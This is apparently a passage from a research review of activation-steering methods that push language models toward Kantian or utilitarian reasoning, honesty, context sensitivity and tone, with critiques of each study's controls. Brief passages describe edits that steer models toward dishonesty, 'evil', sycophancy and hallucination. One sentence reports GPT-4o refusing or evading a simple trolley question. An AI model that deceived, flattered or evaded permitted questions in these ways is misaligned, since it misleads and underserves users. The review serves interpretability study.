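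People also respond to modal words, but less strongly than GPT-4o. One hundred participants rated how clearly a sentence implied an obligation, and adding "must" to everyday sentences raised their average rating from 1.9 to 3.3. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.1 to 4.9. The two rating scales may differ, since the participants' lowest option was 1.

Part of the effect comes from how the question is worded. "I must play with the boy's cars" contains the language of obligation, so calling it deontic isn't clearly a mistake. When Park and colleagues asked whether the sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o said "yes" to almost no everyday sentences, with or without a modal word, though some other models still relied on the modal word. Giving the models four labelled examples and asking them to reason lowered the average share of everyday sentences the models classified as obligations from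 88% to 28%.

Modal words also mattered much less when the models had to apply an obligation. In 110 further scenarios, someone had a duty that they couldn't easily fulfil. For example, a volunteer might be called away by a family emergency. Adding a modal word made little difference to the models' answers about whether the duty still held. All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may depend less on keywords.

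Other small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's answer. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save five. The model said "yes" in 14% of runs when asked "Should I pull the lever?" and in 99% when asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. Most of the other answers to the first question were refusals or evasions, so the low figure didn't reflect a duty-based objection.

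Shi's framing direction could easily have picked up modal words. In the published examples, these words appear in the rule-framed questions: you "should" be careful around strange animals, and the waiting-list rule "must" be followed. A direction that responded only to modal words would separate many of the questions correctly. Adding them to the consequence-framed questions too, as in "Given that we must prevent as much suffering as possible, is this action acceptable?", would show how much of the direction remains when modal words no longer distinguish the two framings.

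## Steering answers toward an ethical school

Shi's framing direction changed Qwen's verdicts, but there was no evidence that it tracked whether the model reasoned from rules or from outcomes. Other researchers have tried to change the reasoning itself. In one study, Llama-2-7B named utilitarianism as its reason in 61% of answers, and editing its activations raised that share to 84% or lowered it to 18%. But a model can name a theory, or sound as if it is applying one, without reasoning from it.

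### Similarity-based steering

Tlaie (2024), in *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, steered Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on a single dilemma about whether to report a parent's crime.

The method uses three prompts: the dilemma, a statement of the target theory and a statement of the theory to avoid. At a given layer, each prompt produces a matrix of activations, with one column per token. Because the prompts differ in length, Tlaie applies singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into patterns ordered by strength, and keeps the same number of patterns for each prompt. The cosine similarities between the dilemma's patterns and those of the two statements then set a scaling factor for the dilemma's activations:

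h ← h × (1 + s_target − s_avoid)

An activation with similarity 0.6 to the target and 0.4 to the rival grows by 20%. Activation addition instead adds the same vector regardless of what the model already represents.

One step in Tlaie's procedure looks unsound. Singular value decomposition leaves the sign of each pattern arbitrary, and flipping a sign changes the cosine similarity. The procedure has no rule for fixing the signs, so part of the scaling may depend on which signs the software happens to return.

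The two statements, however, are unusually well matched. In one, only moral duties matter, regardless of the consequences, and the other swaps duties and consequences. They contain the same thirteen words, so they couldn't be distinguished by word counts.

Tlaie steered each of the model's 18 layers and sampled five responses per layer. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus sorted the responses into eight ethical schools, including act utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. Utilitarian steering produced more utilitarian responses, and Kantian steering produced more that appealed to prior values such as duty. The model still recommended reporting the parent, and only its reasons changed. Steering may have changed which theory the model applied, since both theories can support reporting, or only how it justified a fixed answer.

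Tlaie also reports that the method moved more responses to the target school than activation addition did, with less spillover to other schools. But one example of reduced spillover is a lower share of value-based responses under Kantian steering, which would be a weaker effect on the target. The study used only one dilemma and no random rescaling as a control, so it is best read as an early demonstration.

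### Blocking one theory's branch

*Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) offers a much more developed method, from a different team than the one that prompted models with moral values. Yuan and colleagues tested it on three chat models (Llama-2-7B, the related Vicuna-7B and Yi-1.5-6B) using 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. They used a fixed prompt to ask for a verdict and then a one-sentence reason that began "From a" and named either deontology or utilitarianism.

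Within each layer, attention heads copy information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token with thousands of units. Yuan and colleagues look for "branch points", layers where the model uses the same heads for both theories but different units.

Shared heads are identified by training two linear probes on each attention head's output, one with the deontology part of ETHICS and one with the utilitarianism part. A head counts as shared if both probes predict the labels well enough. Because the ETHICS questions seldom require an ethical theory, a shared head may help the model answer them without representing either theory.

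To find the units for utilitarianism, they take the vector the model uses to score the first token of "utilitarianism" as a possible next token, and select the units whose input weights align with it. They do the same for "deontology".

To favour utilitarianism, they then recompute the units selected only for deontology as if the shared heads had contributed nothing. The other units in that layer keep their original values. The table shows the percentage of answers that named utilitarianism.

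| Model | No steering | Toward utilitarianism | Toward deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61 | 84 | 18 |
| Vicuna-7B | 82 | 60 | 14 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 59 | 91 | 14 |

Steering has large effects in both directions in Llama and Yi. In Vicuna, the utilitarian setting moved the share in the wrong direction, from 82% to 60%, though Yuan and colleagues describe this as a milder response.

The evidence that the theories' paths split at these layers is weak. In Llama, the method selects about 31% of units for utilitarianism and 30% for deontology. About 9.9% of all units belong to both sets, close to the 9.3% expected if the two selections were unrelated. Yuan and colleagues also set the threshold so that any difference between the two sets counted as divergence, which made 25 of Llama's 32 layers branch points. Repeating the procedure with the names of two non-moral topics would show whether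 this pattern is specific to ethical theories.

### Directions from differences in spread

Blocking a branch gives only two settings. For finer control, Yuan and colleagues generate answers to about 14,000 other dilemmas under each setting and record the average hidden state of each answer. They then apply Common Spatial Patterns, a technique for separating two kinds of brain recording. It looks for the direction w with the largest ratio

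(wᵀS_U w)/(wᵀS_D w)

where S_U and S_D are the covariance matrices of the utilitarian and deontological states. The direction with the largest ratio becomes the utilitarian direction u, and the one with the smallest becomes the deontological direction d.

The variance ratio is very different from a difference in means. Each group's average is subtracted first, so the distance between the two averages doesn't affect the ratio. If utilitarian states have a variance of 4 along a direction u and deontological states have a variance of 1, the ratio is 4 wherever the two groups are centred. The ratio also doesn't determine which end of u is more utilitarian, and the derivation includes no rule for choosing.

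Even so, these directions steered better than the alternatives in the study. When Yuan and colleagues aimed for 40% utilitarianism in Llama, they got 41%. Partial least squares, a standard method that uses the group labels, gave 96% with the same target.

### The smallest edit for a requested weight

Let α_U and α_D be the requested weights for the two theories, which add up to 1, and let a = d − u. The method requires the edited hidden state to have a projection a·h equal to log(α_D/α_U). The smallest change that achieves this is

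Δh = [log(α_D/α_U) − a·h] a/‖a‖²

For a request of 80% utilitarianism, the target for a·h is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. If a·h is 0.5 and ‖a‖² is 2, the edit adds −0.94a to h. The edit gives every state the same value of a·h, unlike ordinary steering.

The formula guarantees the projection but not the model's answer, so whether the answers match the request has to be tested. Yuan and colleagues compared the requested weight with the average probability of "utilitarianism" relative to "deontology" at the point where the model names its theory. The table gives the average error, calculated from their results, in percentage points over eleven requests from 0% to 100%.

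| Method | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt stating the two weights | 15.1 | 17.4 |
| Steering the attention heads with the best probes | 10.7 | 16.0 |
| Steering one layer, with directions from prompts naming each theory | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| Full method | 2.2 | 4.7 |

The full method was the most accurate, although Vicuna required an extra step that first blocks one branch. The average error in Yi was 8.6 points.

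The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompting. At requested weights of 0% and 100%, prompting was almost exactly right in both models, so a user who wants purely utilitarian or purely deontological answers doesn't need steering. Prompting did badly at intermediate weights, but the prompt also told the model to decide close cases in favour of the theory with the higher weight. Giving utilitarianism a probability of 91% at a requested 70%, as Llama did, is a reasonable way to follow that instruction.

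### The name of a theory and its reasoning

The study controls well for a general increase in moral language. Every prompt names both theories, and the score compares them only with each other, so such an increase can't raise the score. Using the difference between d and u also removes whatever the two directions have in common.

The main weakness is poor control for wording. The method uses the first token of each theory's name both to help select the units and to measure the outcome, so an edit that only made the word "utilitarianism" more likely would get a high score.

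Yuan and colleagues asked people to check 100 justifications each from Llama and Vicuna, and the reviewers judged that 81% and 85%, respectively, matched the theory named. But a model that has just written "From a utilitarian perspective" will tend to continue with a utilitarian reason, whatever made it choose that word. Inserting the theory's name into unsteered answers would show how much of the match comes from the name alone.

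The best evidence of a deeper effect comes from a test that names neither theory. Llama had to choose between principle A, never violating rights or duties, and principle B, maximising overall welfare. Its choices followed the requested weights. It chose B in 73% of runs when the requested weight was 70%, in 47% at 50% and in 23% at 30%. This suggests that steering doesn't only affect how Llama responds to the theories' names. However, welfare was always option B, so, as with the ETHICS probes, steering Llama toward the letter A or B would give the same result.

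The verdict also comes before the reason in each answer, but Yuan and colleagues don't report how often the verdict changed. The edit could therefore change which theory an answer cites without changing its verdict.

Steering reduced general ability only slightly at most settings. Scores on arithmetic, trivia and translation fell noticeably only in Vicuna and Yi, at settings near pure deontology. GPT-4o rated the answers between 4.1 and 4.9 out of 5 for coherence. But when the researchers blocked a branch in Yi, 11% to 15% of answers broke the required format. The percentages for named theories exclude these answers.

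Reinforcement learning can also move a model toward an ethical theory by rewarding answers that fit it. *MoralReason* (2025) reports scores for three theories on unseen dilemmas, where the model was told only to give its reasoning and a decision. Training for utilitarianism raised the utilitarian score from 0.21 to 0.96 and lowered the deontology score from 0.21 to 0.01. Training for deontology raised the deontology score from 0.21 to 0.66, but it also raised the utilitarian score from 0.21 to 0.27. Most of the gain came from a fall in the score for virtue ethics, which the original model favoured.

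### Sensitivity to context

Steering can also target a pattern of response. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied how details of a situation make a model more willing to break a moral rule. They started with dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages and added one of three kinds of context: the benefits of breaking the rule, a vivid description of the victims' suffering, or the detail that the person affected is a relative. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

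Each kind of context has its own steering vector for Llama-3.1-8B, built from 106 pairs, each a dilemma with and without the added context. The vector is a weighted difference in means. Pairs get more weight if the context made the model more likely to break the rule, and zero weight if it had no effect or the opposite one. The pairs agree moderately well in direction. On Braun's measure of directional agreement, the reported similarities correspond to about 0.45 for benefits and suffering and 0.36 for relatives, somewhat lower than for the most steerable datasets in Braun's thesis.

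On 32 held-out dilemmas, positive steering made the model more likely to break the rule, and negative steering made it less likely. At full strength, steering amplified the effect of context more than a system prompt did for all three kinds. Accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 1 to 3 points.

Sauter and Schirmer interpret this as control over context sensitivity, but they compare the steered answer with context to the unsteered answer without context. They also steered answers to the dilemmas without added context. The table gives the change in the probability of breaking the rule, in percentage points per unit of steering strength.

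| Kind of context | Dilemma with context | Dilemma without context |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Suffering | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Relatives | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The vectors have about the same effect whether or not the context is there. A change in sensitivity should change the gap between the versions with and without it. In the fitted lines, the gap for benefits shrinks slightly, from about 11 points at a strength of −5 to 8 points at +5, when it should grow. The other two fitted gaps also shrink.

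The vectors seem to act either as a substitute for context or as a general push toward breaking rules. The second explanation is plausible because the weighting selects pairs in which rule-breaking increased. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't test morally irrelevant changes to the dilemmas. A vector built from added details about the weather, for example, would help show whether moral context matters.

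### A trained edit for honesty

The methods described so far extract directions from recorded activations, but a researcher can also train an edit to have the desired effect. Clark (2026) does this in *AntiPaSTO* with 800 pairs of unfinished prompts that differ only in whether they call the model honest or dishonest.

Clark modifies the weight matrices that write to the residual stream, by rotating and rescaling their strongest directions. A setting of +1 applies the learned change and −1 reverses it. Training starts from the difference between the hidden states on the honest and dishonest prompts, d_ref. If δ₊ and δ₋ are the changes in that difference at the two settings, the central term of the training objective is

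cos(δ₊, d_ref) × cos(δ₋, d_ref)

The objective rewards cosines of 0.6 and −0.5, whose product is −0.3, because the two settings move in opposite directions. It penalises cosines of 0.6 and 0.5, whose product is +0.3. Other terms keep the text coherent and require the model's preferences to move in opposite directions too.

The test used 1,360 everyday dilemmas in which honesty may conflict with values such as loyalty. The training prompts contained no dilemmas, so this is a demanding test of generalisation. Clark's score, which has a maximum of 100, rises when answers change in the intended direction. It falls when they change in the wrong direction, or when answers change on 40 unrelated control questions about topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours.

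| Method in Gemma-3-1B | Score | Honesty answers changed | Control answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained edit | 31.2 | 29.9% | 47.0% |
| Prompt written by GPT-4o mini | 13.0 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Simple prompt | 4.5 | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Activation addition | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The trained edit has by far the highest score, and only 1.9% of honesty answers moved the wrong way. But it changed a larger share of the control answers than of the honesty answers, so it learned something much broader than honesty. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 Think model, a change from −1 to +1 moved the log-odds by 0.8 on honesty questions, 1.0 on arithmetic and 1.6 on arbitrary preferences.

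Clark concludes that averaging differences fails on this task. However, activation addition changed no answers in Gemma-3-1B, which suggests that the steering was too weak. In Qwen3-4B, it changed almost as many honesty answers as the trained edit (12.0% against 13.2%) and fewer control answers (11.1% against 19.2%).

Training is also unreliable. Most random starting points failed in models above 4 billion parameters, and in Llama-3.1-8B even the best run scored 9.4, against 19.9 for a simple prompt. In Gemma-3-1B, the trained edit beat both kinds of prompt on five of six values, but for friendliness the standard deviation over three runs (15.1) was larger than the average score (12.8).

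### Tests of isolation

The related concepts that an edit must leave unchanged differ from method to method.

| Method | What should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tlaie's rescaling | Kantian reasons, across many dilemmas | Other duty-based reasons and virtue ethics |
| Yuan and colleagues' edit | Choices on which the two theories disagree, with neither theory named | Preference for a letter or for a theory's name |
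| Sauter and Schirmer's vectors | The gap between dilemmas with and without context | Answers to dilemmas without context |
| Clark's trained edit | Answers in which honesty is at stake | Arithmetic, arbitrary preferences and other values |

Unlike Yu and colleagues in their work on moral foundations, the researchers in the last two studies measured what steering should leave unchanged, and it changed.

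For the ethical theories, the most useful dilemmas are those on which a strict Kantian and a utilitarian disagree, such as whether to lie to save a life. If an edit makes the model refuse to lie and explain why the rule holds despite the death, that is much stronger evidence that the edit captures Kantian ethics than a sentence that begins with the right name. The edit should also do this better than one built for utilitarianism, a comparison that Xu and Sun make.

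## Kantian and utilitarian vectors tested against each other

Xu and Sun compared Kantian and utilitarian steering vectors in three open-weight models. Prompts that asked for one theory separated the two theories almost completely, but the steering vectors changed the answers in much the same way whichever theory they were named after.

### The competing-target test

In their competing-target test, Xu and Sun build a Kantian and a utilitarian vector by the same procedure, steer the same model with each, and have a language model score every answer for both theories. Each score is the sum of three rubric criteria divided by six, so it runs from 0 to 1. Scoring both theories matters because one answer can apply both, for instance by calling honesty a duty and also mentioning the harm that lies do. A classifier that assigns each answer to a single school, as in Tlaie's study, can't detect an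 increase in both kinds of reasoning.

Let Δ_F(q) be the change in the score for theory F when the model goes from no steering to a control q, which can be a vector or an instruction. For a target theory t and its rival r, Xu and Sun define

Sel(v_t) = Δ_t(v_t) − Δ_r(v_t)

Spec(t) = Δ_t(v_t) − Δ_t(v_r)

Selectivity compares one vector's effects on two scores, and is high if the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score more than it raises the utilitarian score. Specificity compares two vectors' effects on one score, and is high if the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score more than the utilitarian vector does.

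In one of the dilemmas, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo-3-7B chose to follow the policy, and its response scored 0.83 for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. When the prompt asked for Kantian deontology, the model made the same choice but defended it by appealing to universal laws and respect for persons. That response scored 1.00 for Kantian and 0.00 for utilitarian reasoning. The instruction's selectivity is the change in the Kantian score minus the change in the utilitarian score, or 0.17 − (−0.83) = 1.00. Both scores stayed at 0.83 under either the Kantian or the utilitarian vector, so the vectors' selectivity and specificity are zero.

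Most of the instruction's selectivity in this example comes from removing utilitarian reasons. An answer that already scores 0.83 has little room to become more Kantian, which could hide a real effect of the vector. Xu and Sun repeated the analysis on scales that stretch differences near the top and bottom. Every result stayed in the same class, so this ceiling probably isn't the main reason for the failure.

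They report the average of the two specificities because one vector may be stronger than the other. Suppose both vectors only encourage ethical reasoning in general, and the Kantian vector raises both scores by 0.36 while the utilitarian vector raises both by 0.30. Specificity is then +0.06 for the Kantian theory and −0.06 for the utilitarian one, so the average is correctly zero. The average specificity of a pair also equals its average selectivity, because the unsteered scores cancel in the sum, so vectors and prompts are on the same scale.

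Averaging doesn't remove the problem if only one of the scores responds. Suppose the Kantian vector lowers the utilitarian score by 0.35, the utilitarian vector lowers it by 0.10, and neither affects the Kantian score. The average specificity is (0 + 0.25)/2, or 0.125, even though the utilitarian vector makes the answers less utilitarian. Researchers therefore still need to check which way each score moved when a pair passes the test.

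Xu and Sun set the smallest useful difference at 1/12 (0.083), which is half a rubric point. They use an equivalence test, which places a pair of vectors below this margin only if the upper confidence bound on the pair's average specificity is less than 1/12. An ordinary significance test can't show that two vectors are interchangeable, because a small or noisy study can miss a real difference.

### Results on 32 dilemmas

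Xu and Sun used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. For each theory, they prepared eight sets of prompts, which differed in the source and sample of the situations and in whether the instruction came before or after the situation. They extracted a vector from each set with each of three methods (difference in means, PCA and a linear probe), for a total of 48 vectors per model across the two theories. The three methods gave almost the same directions, with cosines averaging at least 0.97, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

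They added the vectors at layer 20 and tested each recipe at two strengths on eight held-out dilemmas. All six combinations fell below the margin in every model. They then repeated the test on 24 more dilemmas, using the difference in means at the higher strength. The table combines the results for all 32 dilemmas.

| Model | Selectivity of a prompt naming the theory | Average specificity of the vectors | Upper bound | Identical answers |
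|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

All the upper bounds are less than half the margin. The confidence interval for Llama excludes zero, so its vectors probably have a slight specific effect, but this is less than 3% of the prompt's effect.

The last column gives the share of matched pairs in which the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced exactly the same text. These cases need no evaluator, since identical answers must get identical scores. Some are uninformative, because a weak vector may leave the answer unchanged. At the lower strength, 59% of Qwen's pairs matched on the first eight dilemmas, but 38% also matched the unsteered answer. Llama's results are better evidence, because a fifth of its pairs matched and none of those answers was the unsteered one. In those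 pairs, vectors for rival theories had changed the text in exactly the same way.

Identical answers alone can't establish the result. If a share π of the pairs match, the remaining pairs could each differ by a full point, so the average specificity could be as high as 1 − π. Even Qwen's 59% match rate only limits the average to 0.41, about five times the margin. The conclusion therefore also depends on the scores for the pairs that don't match.

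The steering was also fairly weak. The higher strength was 20% of the length of a typical hidden state in Llama, 11% in OLMo and 5% in Qwen. Xu and Sun therefore also tested each vector at its *natural norm*, the length of the average difference between the hidden states under the two instructions. The average specificity was still only 0.02 to 0.03, although in OLMo and Qwen the intervals were too wide to rule out an effect as large as the margin.

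At twice the natural norm, OLMo's pair reached 0.14, but both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian one lowered it further. Averaging fails to catch this problem, so the result isn't a success for the vectors. The answers also lost too much quality to meet the limits Xu and Sun set on coherence and factual accuracy.

Testing other layers produced one more exception. The pair at layer 26 in Llama reached 0.09, again mainly because the Kantian vector lowered the utilitarian score. At layer 28 the figure was zero. One result just over the threshold is not surprising among 24 combinations of model, layer and strength.

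Three of the settings passed a usefulness test on the dilemmas that Xu and Sun used for development, raising the score for each setting's target theory by 0.09 to 0.10. A researcher who looked only at these gains could have reported a success, but the same settings lowered those scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on the held-out dilemmas.

### Shared and specific components

The geometry of the vectors helps explain why they act alike. In the decomposition from the first section, v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d, where s is the shared component and d the specific component. If both vectors have length r and their cosine is c, then

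‖d‖² = ‖v_K − v_U‖²/4 = r²(1 − c)/2

The average cosine between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors was 0.90 in Llama, 0.85 in OLMo and 0.90 in Qwen, or about 0.88 overall. The specific component therefore makes up (1 − 0.88)/2, or 6%, of the squared length, and the shared component makes up the other 94%.

The specific component is √0.06, or 0.24, of the whole vector's length. Adding a Kantian vector of length 1 therefore moves the hidden state 0.24 toward Kantian and away from utilitarian reasoning, and 0.97 in a direction that the utilitarian vector shares. Moving it by 1 along the axis that separates the theories would require a vector about four times as long, which would also move it almost 4 along the shared direction.

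The component that depends on the theory is small but too large to be noise, so the models do represent a difference between the two instructions. Xu and Sun tested this by randomly swapping the Kantian and utilitarian labels within each situation and recalculating how much of the vectors' squared length depended on the theory. This share was 4% to 6% with the real labels and about 0.2% or less in 95% of the shuffled versions.

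Other features of the prompt affected the vectors more than the theory did. Two vectors for the same theory had an average cosine of only 0.70 to 0.84 when one prompt put the instruction before the situation and the other put it after. When the situations came from different sources, the average was 0.65 to 0.82. A Kantian vector was therefore more similar to the matching utilitarian vector than to another Kantian vector from a rearranged prompt. Similarly, for some of Reblitz-Richardson's moral foundations, directions depended more on the dataset than on the foundation.

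### Evidence for a general request

The shared component could represent ethical justification in general, a request to apply some theory, or just the presence of extra text in the prompt. To test the last possibility, Xu and Sun built a vector from a neutral instruction followed by a non-moral paragraph as long as the theories' definitions. Adding this vector did not change either score. Vectors from instructions that named a theory without defining it had cosine similarities above 0.85 with the vectors from full definitions and affected the answers in the same way. The length of the added text can't explain how close these vectors are.

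The filler vector is still not entirely different from the others. Its cosine with them was below 0.55, so up to 30% of a vector's squared length could lie along the filler direction. Xu and Sun also added the filler vector at its own length, so if it was shorter than the theory vectors, it had less chance to affect the answers.

Vectors for two non-moral perspectives, economic and legal, help to distinguish the remaining explanations. They also share a large component, and its cosine with the shared ethical component was about 0.7 in every model. About half of the squared length of the ethical component therefore lies along the direction shared by the economic and legal vectors. The corresponding cosine for optimistic and pessimistic tones was only 0.2 to 0.4, so the ethical component isn't a general response to any instruction. Xu and Sun conclude that it mostly represents a request to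 apply some framework. "Reason from a given perspective" might be a better description, given the economic and legal results.

This request affects the two theories unequally. Adding only the shared component made the answers more Kantian relative to utilitarian in every model, by between a seventh and a third of prompting's selectivity. Part of this shift comes from disturbing the activations at all, since a random vector of the same length also shifted answers that way, by about a tenth of prompting's selectivity. Random changes of that size lower the utilitarian score and barely change the Kantian score. The shared component's effect was clearly larger than the random vector's only in OLMo.

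Even so, this lean can make a Kantian vector look better than it is. The component shared by both vectors shifts the model toward Kantian reasoning, which gives the Kantian vector positive selectivity and makes the utilitarian vector seem to work badly. Researchers who tested only the Kantian vector would find that it raised Kantian reasoning relative to utilitarian reasoning, and might conclude that they had isolated Kantian ethics. They would also need to test the utilitarian vector, because comparing the two scores isn't enough to prevent this mistake.

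### Steering along the separating axis

One way to remove s is to steer only along d, which a direct contrast between Kantian and utilitarian instructions isolates, since v_K − v_U = 2d. At its natural norm, this contrast vector recovered only about a tenth of prompting's selectivity, no more than a random vector as long as the original theory vectors did.

Stronger steering recovered more of prompting's selectivity. At four times the natural norm, the axis recovered 19% to 43%, depending on the model and how Xu and Sun built the axis, while a random vector of comparable length recovered at most 13%. The best results that met the quality limits recovered between a quarter and four tenths of prompting's selectivity. At eight times the norm, Llama and Qwen reached just under half, but output quality was too low, and every answer from OLMo ran to the length limit.

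Removing shared structure can cause problems for other targets too. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that making the directions for five personality traits fully orthogonal reduced the dependence between them but made steering much less effective. The researchers therefore separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the mean over all emotions from each emotion vector. Steering along d does the same for two theories, because the mean of v_K and v_U is s, and subtracting it leaves d and −d. The vectors in Xu and Sun's main test still contained s, so comparing the two studies directly would exaggerate the advantage of emotions over ethical theories.

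Subtracting a mean made vectors more specific to their topics in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, averaged the model's hidden states on fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. Without subtraction, all three vectors promoted the same five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". After the researchers subtracted the average hidden state over general training text, the fantasy vector promoted "enchanted", the science fiction vector "interstellar" and the sports vector "victorious". In GPT-J-6B, the same step raised accuracy on six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, from 29.2% to 45.7%.

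The shared part can also be a writing style. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) studied vectors for mathematical concepts. At high strength, vectors that subtracted only a baseline of generic mathematics made the model write in the style of a derivation. Centred vectors shifted the hidden states toward the intended concept for 48 of 53 concepts in a 32-billion-parameter model. But the measure of success was a projection onto the same concept vector, and the text changed much less.

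With only two theories, though, subtracting the mean makes the Kantian vector the exact reverse of the utilitarian one, because centred vectors always add up to zero. The centred Kantian vector therefore can't distinguish "more Kantian" from "less utilitarian". If n centred vectors have equal length, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(n − 1), which is −1 for two theories but about −0.006 for 171 emotions. The vector for "afraid" can differ from those for "angry" and "sad" in separate directions, and the Kantian vector could differ from other theories' vectors in the same way if the average included virtue ethics and several more theories.

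The scores for the axis are also less certain than those for the main test. When another evaluator model scored the answers, some pushes along the axis showed no gain, or a loss, in the models other than Qwen. We should therefore treat the figure of 0.4 as an upper estimate.

### Why one edited position falls short of a prompt

Even the best steering along the axis left most of prompting's effect unexplained. Prompting often outperforms steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that it beat all the existing steering methods they compared in two Gemma models. Xu and Sun also tried to find out what the vectors were missing.

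An edit made for the specific dilemma the model was answering worked no better than vectors averaged over many situations, so failure to transfer between dilemmas isn't the main problem. To make this edit, the researchers ran the dilemma with the Kantian instruction and with the neutral one, took the difference between the final hidden states at layer 20, and added it to the neutral run. At the end of the prompt, the model then had exactly the hidden state that the Kantian instruction would have produced at that layer.

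Editing several layers didn't solve the problem either. Adding vectors at layers 12, 20 and 26 together acted like adding a stronger vector at one layer. Xu and Sun then replaced the hidden state of the last prompt token at every layer with the one from the Kantian or utilitarian run. The model's prediction for the next token then matched the prompted run exactly, but the answer that followed recovered at most 2% of prompting's selectivity. The two replacements produced the same answer in one of 16 cases in OLMo and nine of 16 in Llama.

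Matching the next token means little here, because the answers in the published example all begin with "Decision:" whichever theory the prompt specifies. The model gives its reasons later, and while it writes them its attention heads can attend to the words of the instruction, which are still neutral in the edited run. Xu and Sun conclude that the instruction takes effect through its own positions in the prompt, and that no single position summarises it. Prefix tuning, which learns extra vectors for later tokens to attend to, would be one way to supply the missing information.

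Work on other targets suggests that trained edits could close much of the gap. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes a model's hidden states while it writes an answer. The change was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector gives every token the same push. They trained an edit of the form

h ← h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

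where z is the steering direction, and w and b determine how strongly the edit acts at each token. The training made the edited hidden states match those from successful prompts as closely as possible.

The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the traits evil, sycophancy and hallucination. All methods are compared at the same coherence as the prompted answers, and higher scores mean the answers show more of the trait.

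| Method | Trait score |
|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 30.2 |
| Trained vector with constant strength, one layer | 50.1 |
| Trained vector with strength set at each token, one layer | 74.7 |
| Trained vectors with constant strength, all layers | 91.3 |
| Trained vectors with strength set at each token, all layers | 96.4 |
| Prompt | 95.7 |

Editing all layers made the largest difference, and setting the strength at each token helped most when the edit used only one layer. The best edit performed as well as the prompt.

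These results don't settle the question for ethical theories. Heyman and Vandeputte measured whether edits produced the requested trait, but not whether an edit for a rival trait would also have produced it. Their method also worked less well for formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed them in 71.9% of cases with the best edit, compared with 85.7% with a prompt, and some instructions seemed to need more than one direction. Choosing a moral theory could resemble either expressing a trait or following a formatting instruction. Yuan and colleagues' calibrated edits act at many layers and gave precise control over which theory an answer named, but nobody has yet run the competing-target test on a trained edit.

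### Abstractness or overlap

Xu and Sun also applied the test to an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, the closest thing to an emotion in their study. They built the tone vectors from the same kind of contrast with a neutral instruction, without subtracting a mean. The table compares the average specificity of the two pairs at one and two times their natural norms, with a margin of 0.083.

| Model | Tone, natural norm | Tone, twice the norm | Theories, natural norm | Theories, twice the norm |
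|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

At twice the norm, the tone pair passed the test in every model, and each vector moved the answers toward its own tone. The other evaluator gave the same result. The test can therefore detect a working vector, and a simple contrast at one layer can produce one.

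At twice the norm, the tone pair's average specificity was about three times that of the theories. The tone vectors' smaller overlap could explain most of that gap, although the result also seems to support the idea that abstract targets are harder to steer, since tone is more concrete than an ethical theory. The tone vectors have cosines of 0.2 to 0.5, and their specific component holds 25% to 40% of the squared length, compared with about 6% for the theories. For vectors of the same total length, the tone component is therefore two to two and a half times as long. The overlap explanation assumes that the vectors have similar lengths and that a push along either separating axis is about equally effective.

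The results for the separating axis fit this explanation. Steering along it at four times its natural norm recovered 19% to 43% of prompting's selectivity, and steering with the tone vectors at twice their norm recovered 28% to 41%. The two pushes are about the same size if the tone vectors are about as long as the theory vectors, since four times the axis's norm is about twice a theory vector's norm. On that assumption, steering between theories works roughly as well as steering between tones once the shared component is removed. The comparison favors the theories, because their figures include the drift that random vectors also cause.

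Comparing tone with ethical theories can't fully separate the two explanations, because the theories are both more abstract and more similar to each other. Testing concrete targets that overlap and abstract targets that don't would be more informative.

Emotions provide examples of the first kind. Hollowell's vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.99 even after subtracting the mean over emotions, so they would almost certainly fail a competing-target test too. They would fail because the two words name nearly the same familiar emotion. In a less extreme example from *PERSONA* (2026), steering toward "nervous" also changed the related trait "careless", by 18% as much as it changed nervousness.

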